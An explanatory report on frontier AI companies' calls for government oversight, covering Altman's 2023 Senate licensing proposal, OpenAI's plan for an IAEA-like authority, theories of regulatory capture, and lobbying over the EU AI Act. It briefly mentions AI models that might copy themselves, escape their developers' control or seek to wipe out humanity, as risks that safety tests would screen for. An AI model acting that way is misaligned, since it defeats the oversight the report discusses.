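# AI developers' calls for government oversight and the dispute over excessive regulation

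## The parties, the kinds of rule in dispute and the charge of regulatory capture

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A few companies, called frontier developers, train such models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Since 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have asked governments to oversee this work, arguing that future models could do catastrophic harm or escape human control. Their companies have also opposed particular rules. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate committee that an agency should license the most capable models. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on companies training such models.

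The requests have grown stronger since. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested giving the US government the authority to block the training or release of a model, and OpenAI's founders called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, replied that Amodei's plan was "regulatory capture" because it imposes fixed costs that a large company can absorb but a startup cannot.

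A sincere company and a cynical one could both behave this way. Telling them apart requires knowing what each party wants, which kind of rule is in dispute, and what the charge of regulatory capture means.

### The parties

Frontier developers disagree about how AI should be governed. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the policy statements of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and found that the most consequential disagreement was over whether to slow or stop frontier development at all. Investors finance these companies and their smaller rivals. Chipmakers, especially Nvidia, sell more as more firms train and run models. Open-model developers, such as France's Mistral and China's DeepSeek, publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download and alter them. These developers cannot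 monitor every use or recall a model later, so a rule that assumes such control can amount to a ban.

Safety groups, mostly nonprofits, worry mainly about catastrophe from a model that helps someone build a weapon or that its makers cannot control. Consumer and labour groups give priority to more immediate harms, such as fraud, danger to children and lost jobs.

Governments are also parties to the dispute. The US federal government could set one rule for the whole country, but eleven weeks after Amodei's first appeal, in September 2026, VandeHei and Allen counted one voluntary accord and no new laws. Some states, including California and New York, have passed their own laws. The European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, covers companies that offer models in the EU market, wherever they are based.

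### Six kinds of oversight

Suppose a company has trained a model that finds flaws in software better than any earlier one, and plans to release it on 1 March. What it must do before then depends on the kind of oversight. The six kinds below are listed roughly from least to most binding.

Under a voluntary commitment, a company might promise to test whether its model can break into a power company's network and to share the result with officials. If it skips the test, it loses little more than some reputation. The accord that the laboratories signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 is a voluntary commitment. Wheeler argues in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* that such promises are not enough.

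A transparency law adds duties that a state can enforce. The company must publish its safety policy, explain how it applied the policy to this model, and report serious incidents afterwards, or pay a fine. It can still release the model on 1 March, even if officials dislike what it publishes. According to Pielemeier and colleagues' summary, Anthropic's proposals include giving companies fifteen days to report the theft of a model's weights.

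In a third-party audit, an outside body checks the company's work, and the audit's value depends largely on what the auditor has to check. Google has proposed annual audits that would at first check whether a company followed its own stated process. The software-breaking model could pass such an audit even if no one had judged it safe. Anthropic would have assessors assigned at random so that developers couldn't choose lenient ones.

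Legal liability does not delay a model's release, but it can make the company pay for harm the model causes. If a gang used the model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital could sue, and a court would decide whether the company had taken reasonable care. Liability is hard to rank against other kinds of rule by strictness, because fear of a ruinous judgment may discipline a company more than an audit would. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes letting developers opt in to oversight by government-authorised private bodies in return for protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse.

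Under prior approval, the company must apply and wait for permission, so it can't be sure of releasing on 1 March. Microsoft's 2023 blueprint called for a regulator that would license models for deployment and data centres for training. Anthropic wants an agency that can test frontier models and block a release that poses a significant risk of catastrophic harm. That power can be weaker than licensing if the release can go ahead when the agency doesn't respond. Google prefers that developers certify their own models to an industry-funded body under government supervision. Meta rejects any review before release.

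International inspection can begin long before a model is released. Inspectors from a body set up by several governments would visit the data centre and compare the training run with what the company had declared. The treaty authorising the inspections would also bind the company's own government. Anthropic has suggested something like SALT, the Cold War talks on limiting nuclear arms, as a way for the United States and China to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems that then do the same.

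A company can support a transparency law and oppose a liability bill without contradicting itself, because these are different kinds of rule. It is harder to explain why a company would call for strong rules in general but resist a weaker specific proposal.

### What "excessive regulation" means

Few of the companies object to regulation as such. The phrase "excessive regulation" covers at least five separate complaints:

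- The rule comes too early, before anyone knows enough to write it well.
- It aims at the wrong risks, or at models when the harm lies in how people use them.
- It duplicates other rules, so that a company answers the same question many times over.
- It delays release, and people go without a useful product in the meantime.
- It cedes ground to China, whose developers do not bear the same costs.

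Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that AI laws come too early. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, he holds that legislators lack both technical facts and knowledge that people acquire only by trial and error, such as which risks a given user would accept for which convenience. He observes that scientists still disagree about whether moderate drinking is harmful after a century of research, and that legislators know far less about generative AI. He argues that a statute would make their guesses binding. He would rely instead on the general law of fraud, contract and negligence, which courts can extend case by case.

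One objection to regulating only the uses of AI is the scale of the harm it could do. Ball, who is himself wary of a central regulator, imagines AI agents that commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day. Under such a law, the police must chase each fraud while the developer has little duty to prevent the next. A lawsuit is also a poor remedy for the kind of catastrophe that the companies themselves warn of.

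Ball does share the complaint about wrong targets, and he would regulate companies instead of models. Many rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, known as a compute threshold. Legislators wrote several of these thresholds before the arrival of "reasoning" models, which gain much of their skill in a later stage of training. The thresholds would have missed some models that were plainly at the frontier. A fixed threshold also covers more firms, including smaller ones, as computing gets cheaper.

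On duplication, Dickinson cites a count of 1,000 AI-related bills in state and federal legislatures in the first four months of 2025. Most of the burden would come from the much smaller number that pass and conflict with one another. Pielemeier and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as saying that holding a release back "even by a month" could make the United States lose its lead.

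These complaints can conflict. A single federal licensing agency would end duplication among the states but lengthen the wait before every release. Anyone who calls a rule excessive should therefore say which fault it has.

### Regulatory capture

Sacks's charge has a long history in economics. Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that an industry usually obtains its own regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". This idea is now called "regulatory capture", though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase in the article.

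Stigler's argument starts from the state's power to coerce, which an industry can use to get subsidies, keep out new firms, hold back substitute products or fix prices. Keeping out new firms is often worth more than cash, because newcomers would claim a share of any subsidy. His example was American oil refiners, who obtained import quotas that cost consumers about $5 billion a year. The refiners would have been as happy with $2.5 billion in cash if they had not had to share it with every new refinery. He also noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated US airlines, had not let in a single new trunk carrier since its creation in 1938. Voters put up with such rules because each loses too little to make the subject worth studying, while the industry gains enough to pay for campaigns and lobbyists.

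Stigler allowed for exceptions that people who cite him tend to leave out. A government may impose regulation on an industry that does not want it. Small firms can have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest only 3.8 percent. Regulation may also benefit an industry other than the one regulated. In the early 1930s Texas and Louisiana set a payload limit of 7,000 pounds for trucks that competed with the railways, and twice that for trucks that did not. Ball expects similar pressure on any central AI regulator from lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies whose work AI threatens. He adds that in recent decades technology companies have seldom lobbied for barriers against competitors.

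Later writers disagree about how much the word "capture" should cover. Ernesto Dal Bó's 2006 review of the research, which Dickinson quotes, defines it broadly as any process by which special interests affect state intervention, and narrowly as the process by which regulated monopolies come to manipulate the agencies that supervise them. The broad definition covers almost all successful lobbying, including by safety groups and unions, so it makes "capture" a weak accusation. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) sets a stricter test, under which an industry must, by its own intent and action, repeatedly direct regulation away from the public interest and towards its own.

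Carpenter and Moss also describe "corrosive" capture, in which firms weaken regulation or its enforcement. This matters for AI because critics can then accuse a company of capture whether it lobbies for a licensing agency or against one. Showing that capture has occurred does not settle what to do about it. Carpenter and Moss call capture weak when special interests have reduced a rule's benefits but the public is still better off than with no rule.

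Regulatory capture can happen in several ways. The familiar one is lobbying, through campaign money, pressure on politicians, and well-paid jobs for officials who favoured the industry while in office. Lancieri and Zingales, writing on the fiftieth anniversary of Stigler's article, add control of information. A well-meaning official who learns nearly everything from the industry may come to believe that what suits the industry suits the public. Frontier AI is highly vulnerable to this kind of capture. An agency that wanted to know whether the software-breaking model was dangerous might find that the only good test was the developer's own, and adopt it as the standard. Dickinson warns of this problem, in which large companies present their internal practices as "best practices" and competitors who build differently struggle to comply.

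The remaining route to capture is a shared outlook. Officials who deal with an industry every day can start to think as it does, and politicians can appoint people who already do. An official from a safety-minded laboratory and one from a venture capital firm would each bring a view of what matters, even if neither took any money. This route is the hardest to prove, since politicians may also appoint like-minded experts because voters asked for them.

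Lancieri and Zingales propose a "screaming test". A rule that protects consumers should hurt the industry a little, so if the industry doesn't object, that suggests the rule is useless or helps incumbents. The test assumes that companies in an industry react the same way, so it gives no clear result when Anthropic asks for a government power to block releases and Meta rejects the premise.

### Baptists and bootleggers

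In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Yandle explained how people pursuing a good cause and people seeking private gain come to support the same law. He was then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, and had been surprised that companies sometimes feared the repeal of costly rules. His example was the ban on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists backed it because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, gained because it closed their legal competitors for the day. The Baptists supplied the public argument, and politicians could please both groups.

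In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle added that the self-interested party cares about the details of a rule, a point that is more useful for judging actual bills. Bootleggers wanted a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays, not on drinking it. His best example is the US Clean Air Act of 1977, which required costly scrubbers on every new coal-fired power plant, even one that burned clean coal. Most environmental groups welcomed the law. So did producers of dirty coal in the eastern states, because it removed the advantage their western rivals had from selling cleaner coal.

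How much an AI safety rule would help large incumbents therefore depends on its design. A large incumbent would benefit from a rule requiring an expensive audit of every model, however small, but would benefit much less if small developers were exempt. The theory does not imply that the Baptists are wrong, and one person can be both Baptist and bootlegger, since a chief executive may believe that AI is dangerous and also stand to gain from the remedy.

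### Why benefit does not reveal motive

In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railways. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public demand for supervision, while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of regulatory capture. Carpenter and Moss object that it records only what one man with a stake in the matter expected. The letter does not show whether the commission did serve the railways.

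Their wider objection is that any regulation redistributes money, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. A company's gain may be accidental, or a by-product of a rule that serves the public. Drug approval is an example. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's argument that large firms bear the cost of proving a drug safe and effective far more easily than small ones do, even if the requirement is on balance good for health. To establish capture, Carpenter and Moss want a stated, falsifiable account of the public interest, evidence that policy moved away from it, and evidence that the industry intentionally caused much of the shift. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) cites a 2024 paper by Kevin Wei and colleagues that examines capture in AI policy itself.

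The same caution applies to a company that opposes a safety bill, which may be protecting its profits or objecting to bad drafting. Since motives can't be observed, it is better to ask four questions about each dispute that can be answered from the record. What did the company ask for, including the kind of oversight and who would run it? What did it oppose, and did it propose amendments or try to defeat the whole bill? Would the burden have fallen on every developer, only on those above some threshold, or, if no rule passed, on the public? And what law or practice resulted? The last question matters because a company risks little by requesting something no legislature is likely to grant.

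## OpenAI's 2023 call for a licensing agency and an international inspectorate

On 16 May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Sam Altman appeared before a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee and asked for a regulator. The other witnesses were Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for his criticism of current AI. Senator Richard Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming before the Senate to plead for regulation (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*).

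### What Altman asked for

Senator John Kennedy asked each witness to name two or three reforms they would make if they had a free hand. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Altman said he would create an agency to license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities, with the power to revoke the licence. A model would have to pass specific safety tests before release, such as whether it could copy itself and escape from its developer's computers. Experts from outside both the company and the agency would audit the results.

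This was a strong form of prior approval. Senator Lindsey Graham compared the agency to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses US nuclear plants, and Altman agreed that the agency should be able to put a company out of business. In his softer prepared text, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements", along with incentives to comply. Registration alone would only have required a company to tell the government what it was doing.

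Senator Jon Ossoff asked which models the law would cover. Altman said the easiest threshold would be an amount of computation, though the figure would have to change as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on what a model could do, such as helping to create new biological agents or manipulating people's beliefs. A company can estimate computation before training starts, whereas an agency that relied on capabilities might have to test a model to learn whether the law covered it. Start-ups, researchers and open-source developers below the threshold would work under a lighter framework, perhaps with some rules.

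GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, would not have needed a licence. Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that the scheme was meant for models approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, rather than for what models could do at the time. The proposal would therefore have placed almost no burden on OpenAI in 2023, so it is weak evidence of the company's motives.

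Senator Josh Hawley asked Altman about an open letter, signed by Marcus, that called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Altman rejected the pause, saying that what mattered was whether a model passed audits and safety tests. He also said that OpenAI had no plans to start training GPT-5 within six months. The pause would have had little effect on the company, so self-interest is a weak explanation for his opposition.

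Hawley also doubted the agency itself. He said regulators usually end up controlled by the industries they oversee, and asked why not let people sue instead. Unlike the proposed licence, a federal right to sue would have applied to ChatGPT as it then existed. Altman replied that he thought people could already sue OpenAI, and that he would welcome clearer laws. Marcus objected that litigation can take a decade or more.

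### The plan for superintelligence

Six days later, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever extended the idea worldwide in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They used "superintelligence" to mean AI dramatically more capable than even AGI. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI systems would outdo experts in most fields and produce as much as one of the largest corporations.

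They first proposed coordination among the leading projects. Major governments could set up a joint project that existing efforts would join, or the developers could agree to limit how much AI capability grows each year. The three authors did not explain how to measure that growth. The second option is an early version of pacing, the deliberate slowing of progress that the heads of the laboratories took up again in late 2026.

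OpenAI also called for an international authority, "something like an IAEA" (International Atomic Energy Agency), to oversee every project above a threshold of capability or computing power. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test whether a developer met safety standards, and restrict how widely it deployed a model. OpenAI expected to reach this in stages. Companies would first adopt some of the requirements voluntarily, and individual countries could then put them into law. The authority would deal only with existential risk, leaving each country to decide matters such as what an AI may say.

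The remaining element was technical research into how to make a superintelligence safe, which OpenAI called an open problem. Much of the rest of the proposal depends on this research, because inspectors can check a system against a standard only if somebody knows what a safe system looks like.

OpenAI proposed broad exemptions that would let companies and open-source projects develop models below "a significant capability threshold" without burdens such as licences or audits. It judged the risks of existing systems to be in line with those of other internet technologies. Less than a week earlier, however, Altman had told the Senate hearing that independent audits of a model's accuracy were very important, and he had not limited the remark to future systems.

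The plan is also in tension with OpenAI's argument that nobody could reliably stop the creation of superintelligence. OpenAI reasoned that the cost of building it falls every year and more groups are trying, so stopping it would take something like global surveillance, and even that might fail. But cheaper training and more developers would also make it harder for an inspectorate to find secret projects.

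### How far the nuclear comparison goes

The IAEA dates from 1957. Its strongest powers come from the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which obliges countries without nuclear weapons to let the agency verify that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors measure the material, seal containers, install cameras and take samples that can reveal undeclared work. Many countries have also signed an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access.

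The International Atomic Energy Agency cannot license a reactor or shut one down, and its safety standards are mostly advisory. If a country cheats, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next year and tested a bomb in 2006.

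The international authority OpenAI proposed would have been much stronger than the International Atomic Energy Agency, the body it was based on, because it could have restricted deployment. National regulators such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission have that power over nuclear plants, but no international agency does.

Nuclear inspectors can look for plutonium, which is difficult to make and leaves traces. The IAEA treats about eight kilograms as enough for a bomb. The nearest equivalent in AI is the advanced chips in large data centres. OpenAI suggested tracking computing power and energy use, and at the hearing Altman pointed to the small number of competitive chips and to American power over the companies that make them. A data centre that uses as much electricity as a town is hard to hide, but a count of its chips shows only how much training a developer could do. To learn what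 a model can do, inspectors would have to test it, probably inside the company and among its trade secrets. The computation needed for a given capability also falls from year to year, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not fall much. A thief could also copy a finished model to another country, because it is a file.

A government can compel a company by refusing or revoking its licence, but compelling a state is much harder. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's compulsory inspections apply to countries without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, choose which of their civilian sites to open. A similar AI treaty would exempt the United States and China, which produce most frontier models, from compulsory inspection. According to Hendrix, Altman proposed that the United States set standards first and use its position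 in the chip supply chain to bring other countries along. That might work on countries that depend on American chips, but it would work less well on China as China makes more of its own, and it would not bind the United States.

The comparison does support the more modest claim that rival states will sometimes let outsiders count something dangerous, but it only weakly supports creating an authority that decides which models a company may release.

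### The first critics

At the hearing, Marcus warned of regulatory capture, saying that a new agency might only appear to act while its requirements kept small companies out. He still wanted an agency, and a stricter one than Altman did. His version would require a safety review before any company released a product to 100 million people, a rule that would have covered ChatGPT.

Investors and open-source developers made the charge more bluntly. In September 2023 the venture capitalist Bill Gurley said that the incumbents meeting with the government were talking down open-source AI "because they know it's their biggest threat" (Fortune, 2023). Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a milder case to the Senate intelligence committee that month. In *Testimony of Yann LeCun*, LeCun (2023) argued that AI was better developed openly than "behind closed doors by a handful of companies",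 because openness let outsiders find flaws and build on the work. He accepted that some models should stay closed and welcomed work with regulators on transparency and testing requirements.

By 29 October, LeCun's tone had changed. In a post on X that DailyAI reproduced, he accused Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying" and attempted regulatory capture. He wrote that if regulation killed open-source AI, a few companies on the American West Coast and in China would control what people read and see. LeCun's employer, Meta, also had an interest in the matter because it published the weights of its Llama models.

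Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who had taught Altman at Stanford, called licensing a "massively, colossally dumb idea" in an interview that SiliconANGLE (2023) quoted. He argued more fully in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* that large companies that would rather not compete with open-source software were stoking fear to obtain rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them.

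Apart from any question of motives, Ng argued that governments should regulate AI products rather than the underlying models, with stricter duties for products that reach more people. He compared models to electric motors. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but either could drive a dangerous medical device or equipment in a bioweapons laboratory, so governments regulate the devices and the weapons rather than the motors.

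This argument works well against a compute threshold, which Altman himself thought second best, but less well against a capability threshold. A motor contributes only power to a weapon, whereas a model might contribute expertise that the builder lacks. Hirono had made a related point to Montgomery, who also wanted to regulate uses. She said that models are hard to sort by use because the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud. Ng answered that expertise from a model would not be enough, since most of the biologists he had consulted thought that making a bioweapon would remain hard even with AI. A good part of the dispute over licences was therefore about how dangerous the models would become.

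Ng offered a rough calculation of the risk of extinction. He put the chance that a leading AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity at less than 1 in 1,000, the chance that other systems fail to stop it at less than 1 in 100, and the chance that it then gains the means at less than 1 in 100. The product is less than 1 in 10 million over a century. He presented the figures as an illustration. The second estimate is the weakest, because a training flaw that corrupted one leading system might well be present in the others he expected to stop it.

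Other critics said that talk of distant dangers drew attention away from present ones. Montgomery told the senators that existing regulators could act immediately, and that waiting for a new agency might delay action on "real risks right now". Ng thought that leaders in Congress and the White House had limited time for AI and were spending it on the wrong fears. Marcus described a chatbot that had falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment, and another that seemed to have played a part in a suicide. The licence Altman proposed would not have addressed either case. He did support separate measures for current systems, including labels on AI-generated images and a right for users to keep their data out of training, and the senators spent most of the hearing on current risks. A legislature could in principle pursue both agendas, but one that passes few technology laws may have to choose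 between them.

### The reply from the exemption

Altman answered the charge of regulatory capture before most of his critics made it. He told Senator Peter Welch that regulatory pressure "should be on us", and on Google and the few others in the lead, because a burden that OpenAI could carry might crush a smaller company. On its face, this approach leaves room for new competitors, since a start-up that builds a medical chatbot on a modest model would never have to deal with the agency.

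The exemption is a good answer for that start-up, but it does less for a company that wants to compete with OpenAI at the frontier, which would need a licence just as it became a serious rival. It does little for Meta, a large company that was unwilling to keep its models closed. Altman also told Senator Cory Booker that only a few companies would ever be able to train frontier models, because of the resources required. If he was right, a licence would add little to the existing barrier, though the cost of compliance, which later research has tried to measure, would still matter to a company that could only just afford the computing. The effect on competition would depend on where the agency set the threshold and whether it raised the figure as computing became cheaper, and OpenAI left both questions open.

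### What became of the proposal

Senators from both parties supported a federal AI agency at the hearing, including Durbin, Graham, Welch and Booker, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, was more guarded. He said Congress could create ten new agencies, but companies would "run circles around 'em" unless the agencies had money and scientific expertise.

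Congress did not create a licensing agency. The closest measure to Altman's threshold was in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report to the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The order did not require a licence, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Meanwhile, OpenAI was lobbying in Brussels over the EU's AI Act, and by May 2025 Altman was asking the Senate for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", as Fortune (2025) reported.

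The international half of the plan lasted longer. On 19 February 2026 Altman told the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi that the world "urgently" needs to regulate AI, according to Arab News' *OpenAI’s Altman says world ‘urgently’ needs AI regulation* (2026). He expected that the world "may need something like the IAEA for international coordination of AI", according to The Standard's *OpenAI's Altman says world urgently needs AI regulation*. In 2023 he and his colleagues had thought such a body would probably be needed and had listed its powers to inspect and restrict. His 2026 remark was instead about coordination and responding quickly to events.

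The summit was a poor place to win support for either version. Brookings (2026) observed that the summit's agenda had moved from safety towards spreading the use of AI, and that the US government was open to voluntary cooperation but opposed formal global governance of AI. Altman's original plan for an international body had relied on US leadership.

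## Lobbying over the European Union's AI Act

When Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, OpenAI had already spent almost a year lobbying in Brussels to narrow the AI Act, which was much closer to becoming law than his proposal. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, had proposed the act in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then argued over it until 2024.

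### What the Act regulates

The European Commission designed the Act to regulate uses of AI. The Commission's *AI Act* describes four levels of risk. The law bans nine practices, including social scoring and, from December 2026, apps that make fake nude images of real people. It classes other uses as high-risk, such as sorting job applications, marking exams and scoring people for credit. Companies that sell software for these uses must document it, manage its risks and make sure a person can oversee it. At the next level, companies mainly have to tell people they are dealing with AI. The Act sets no rules for most other software.

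A general-purpose model fits this scheme badly because it has no single use. Legislators wrote a separate chapter for such models, with two levels of duty, rather than calling them all high-risk or putting the whole burden on whoever used one for something risky. Since August 2025 every provider of a general-purpose model has had to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in Biden's executive order, poses "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must also test it, reduce any risks found, secure it against theft and report serious incidents.

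The AI Act does not require developers to get permission before releasing a model in the EU, but it is stricter than a transparency law. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million.

### OpenAI's requests and the adopted text

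*OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), published in TIME, reconstructs the company's lobbying from documents that the Commission released under freedom-of-information rules. Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022 and said they were worried that general-purpose systems would count as high-risk by default. In September OpenAI sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page paper with proposed wording, so its main requests can be compared with the law.

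OpenAI's largest request concerned that default. A draft then before the Council exempted a provider that ruled out high-risk uses in its instructions, unless it had "sufficient reasons" to expect misuse. OpenAI objected that this would reward companies for not looking for misuse, which is a fair criticism of the drafting. It proposed instead that the exemption cover any provider that ruled out high-risk uses, periodically assessed the possibility of misuse and took reasonable steps against it.

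OpenAI got the result it most wanted, since the adopted Act does not treat a model as high-risk merely because it is general, but it did not get the exemption. The Council kept the disputed wording in its December 2022 position, and the separate chapter on models later replaced the whole arrangement. That chapter requires the provider of a model above the threshold to assess and reduce risks, regardless of which uses its instructions forbid. OpenAI had offered to make those assessments in exchange for an exemption, but they became compulsory for its largest models. A spokesperson told Perrigo that the company supported the separate category.

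It is hard to credit OpenAI with this change, because so many others wanted something similar. Google and Microsoft had argued that the strictest duties belonged with companies that applied a model to a high-risk use. The US government told EU negotiators in October 2022 that putting risk-management duties on every general-purpose provider would be "very burdensome" and sometimes impossible, according to Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022). Mozilla's *How the EU can take on the challenge posed by general-purpose AI* (2024) argued for sharing the duties along the supply chain. The Commission was also leaning this way before OpenAI got involved. Its February 2020 white paper tied high risk to the sector and the intended use, according to *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (2023). But ChatGPT's popularity surprised EU legislators,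 as Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter note in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (2024), and made it much harder to leave models out of the law.

A draft report by two parliamentary committees included a clause that would have made a system high-risk if it produced text that could pass for human writing. OpenAI also asked for this clause to be removed, and suggested relying on the Act's article on transparency, amended if necessary to require measures such as watermarks. Parliament dropped the clause, and the adopted Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told Perrigo. The outcome did match OpenAI's request, but the clause would have covered a tool that drafts thank-you notes, so legislators had a good reason to drop it without any prompting.

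The evidence that OpenAI influenced the Act is stronger for its request on schools and hiring. The 2021 draft listed "advertising vacancies" as a high-risk use, which might have covered an OpenAI customer that used GPT-3 to help people write job descriptions. OpenAI asked legislators to limit the list to uses that materially affect someone's opportunities. The adopted text refers to "targeted" job advertisements and exempts systems that pose no significant risk, including those that do not materially influence a decision. Daniel Leufer of the digital-rights group Access Now told Perrigo that an exemption added after OpenAI's paper "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". The wording is close to OpenAI's request and the timing fits, but every seller of office or classroom software had reason to want the same exemption.

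OpenAI asked that companies be allowed to change a system to make it safer without a new assessment, but it mostly did not get this. The Act requires no new assessment for changes that the provider planned for in its original assessment, but it has no general exemption for safety improvements.

Leufer summed up the paper as "trust us to self-regulate". He complained that OpenAI boasted of its safeguards to politicians and then refused to have them made a legal minimum. This complaint is a little unfair, because OpenAI's proposed exemption would have written some of those safeguards into law as conditions, though the company would have had wide discretion over what counted as a reasonable safeguard. OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views, and that both the draft law and its own public statements had changed since 2022.

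Altman was blunter in public. In May 2023, days after calling for licences in Washington, he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He soon withdrew the remark and said the company had no plans to leave. His two positions do not contradict each other, but unlike the licence he had proposed, the European rules would have applied to products that OpenAI was already selling.

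### France, Germany, Italy and Mistral

The separate chapter was nearly cut in the last weeks of negotiation. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper that proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models, the term negotiators then used for general-purpose models. Developers would have published a description of each model and would not at first have faced penalties for breaking a code. The three governments wanted the Act to regulate applications of AI rather than the models themselves.

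France and Germany each had a company to protect: Mistral, which had started in Paris that spring, and Aleph Alpha, Germany's best-known model developer. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued publicly for regulating applications. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, was one of Mistral's advisers and shareholders.

The three governments lost on the main point, because the December 2023 agreement kept binding duties on models, but the details were more favorable to them. Parliament's version would have required risk assessments for all foundation models. The final version required them only for models with systemic risk, and Mistral's models were below the threshold at the time. Developers could also use a code of practice to show compliance. The joint paper does not fully account for these concessions, since Spain, which chaired the Council's negotiations, had suggested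 heavier duties for the most capable models in October.

In February 2024 Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and an investment of €15 million, and some members of Parliament asked whether the European start-up had been lobbying on Microsoft's behalf. The investment does not show that it had. Mistral was a small company trying to catch up with OpenAI, so it had its own reasons to dislike the Act's duties, and its government had reason to consider its objections.

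### Counting the lobbyists

In November 2023, Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate influence, published a count of the meetings on AI that senior Commission officials had held that year. Of the 97 meetings, 84 were with industry and trade associations, 12 with civil-society groups and one with academics. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl later added up the lobbying spending that technology companies and their associations declare in the EU's transparency register. The total was €151 million a year in 2025, up from €113 million in 2023.

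Both groups are arguing a position, but the data they use is public. The spending figure is less useful here because it covers every digital law and relies on what organisations choose to declare. The count of meetings is good evidence of unequal access, but it can't show what that access achieved, and an official drafting rules for a new technology would need to meet its makers often in any case.

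### The code of practice and Meta's refusal

The Act leaves much of the detail to a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

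The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, which covers catastrophic risk. It called other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions over-reach, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Google signed the code but warned that parts of the Act could have unintended consequences.

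Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for AI. *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) quotes the company's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, as saying that the code created legal uncertainties and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He added that it would hold back frontier models in Europe and the companies building on them. The complaint about scope has some merit. The Act requires providers of the largest models to evaluate them, while signatories to the code are generally expected to bring in independent outside evaluators as well. Signing also doesn't guarantee that a company has met its legal duties, because the code does not create a legal presumption of compliance. But Meta is still bound by the Act, so it has to show by other means that it complies, and it can expect more inspections.

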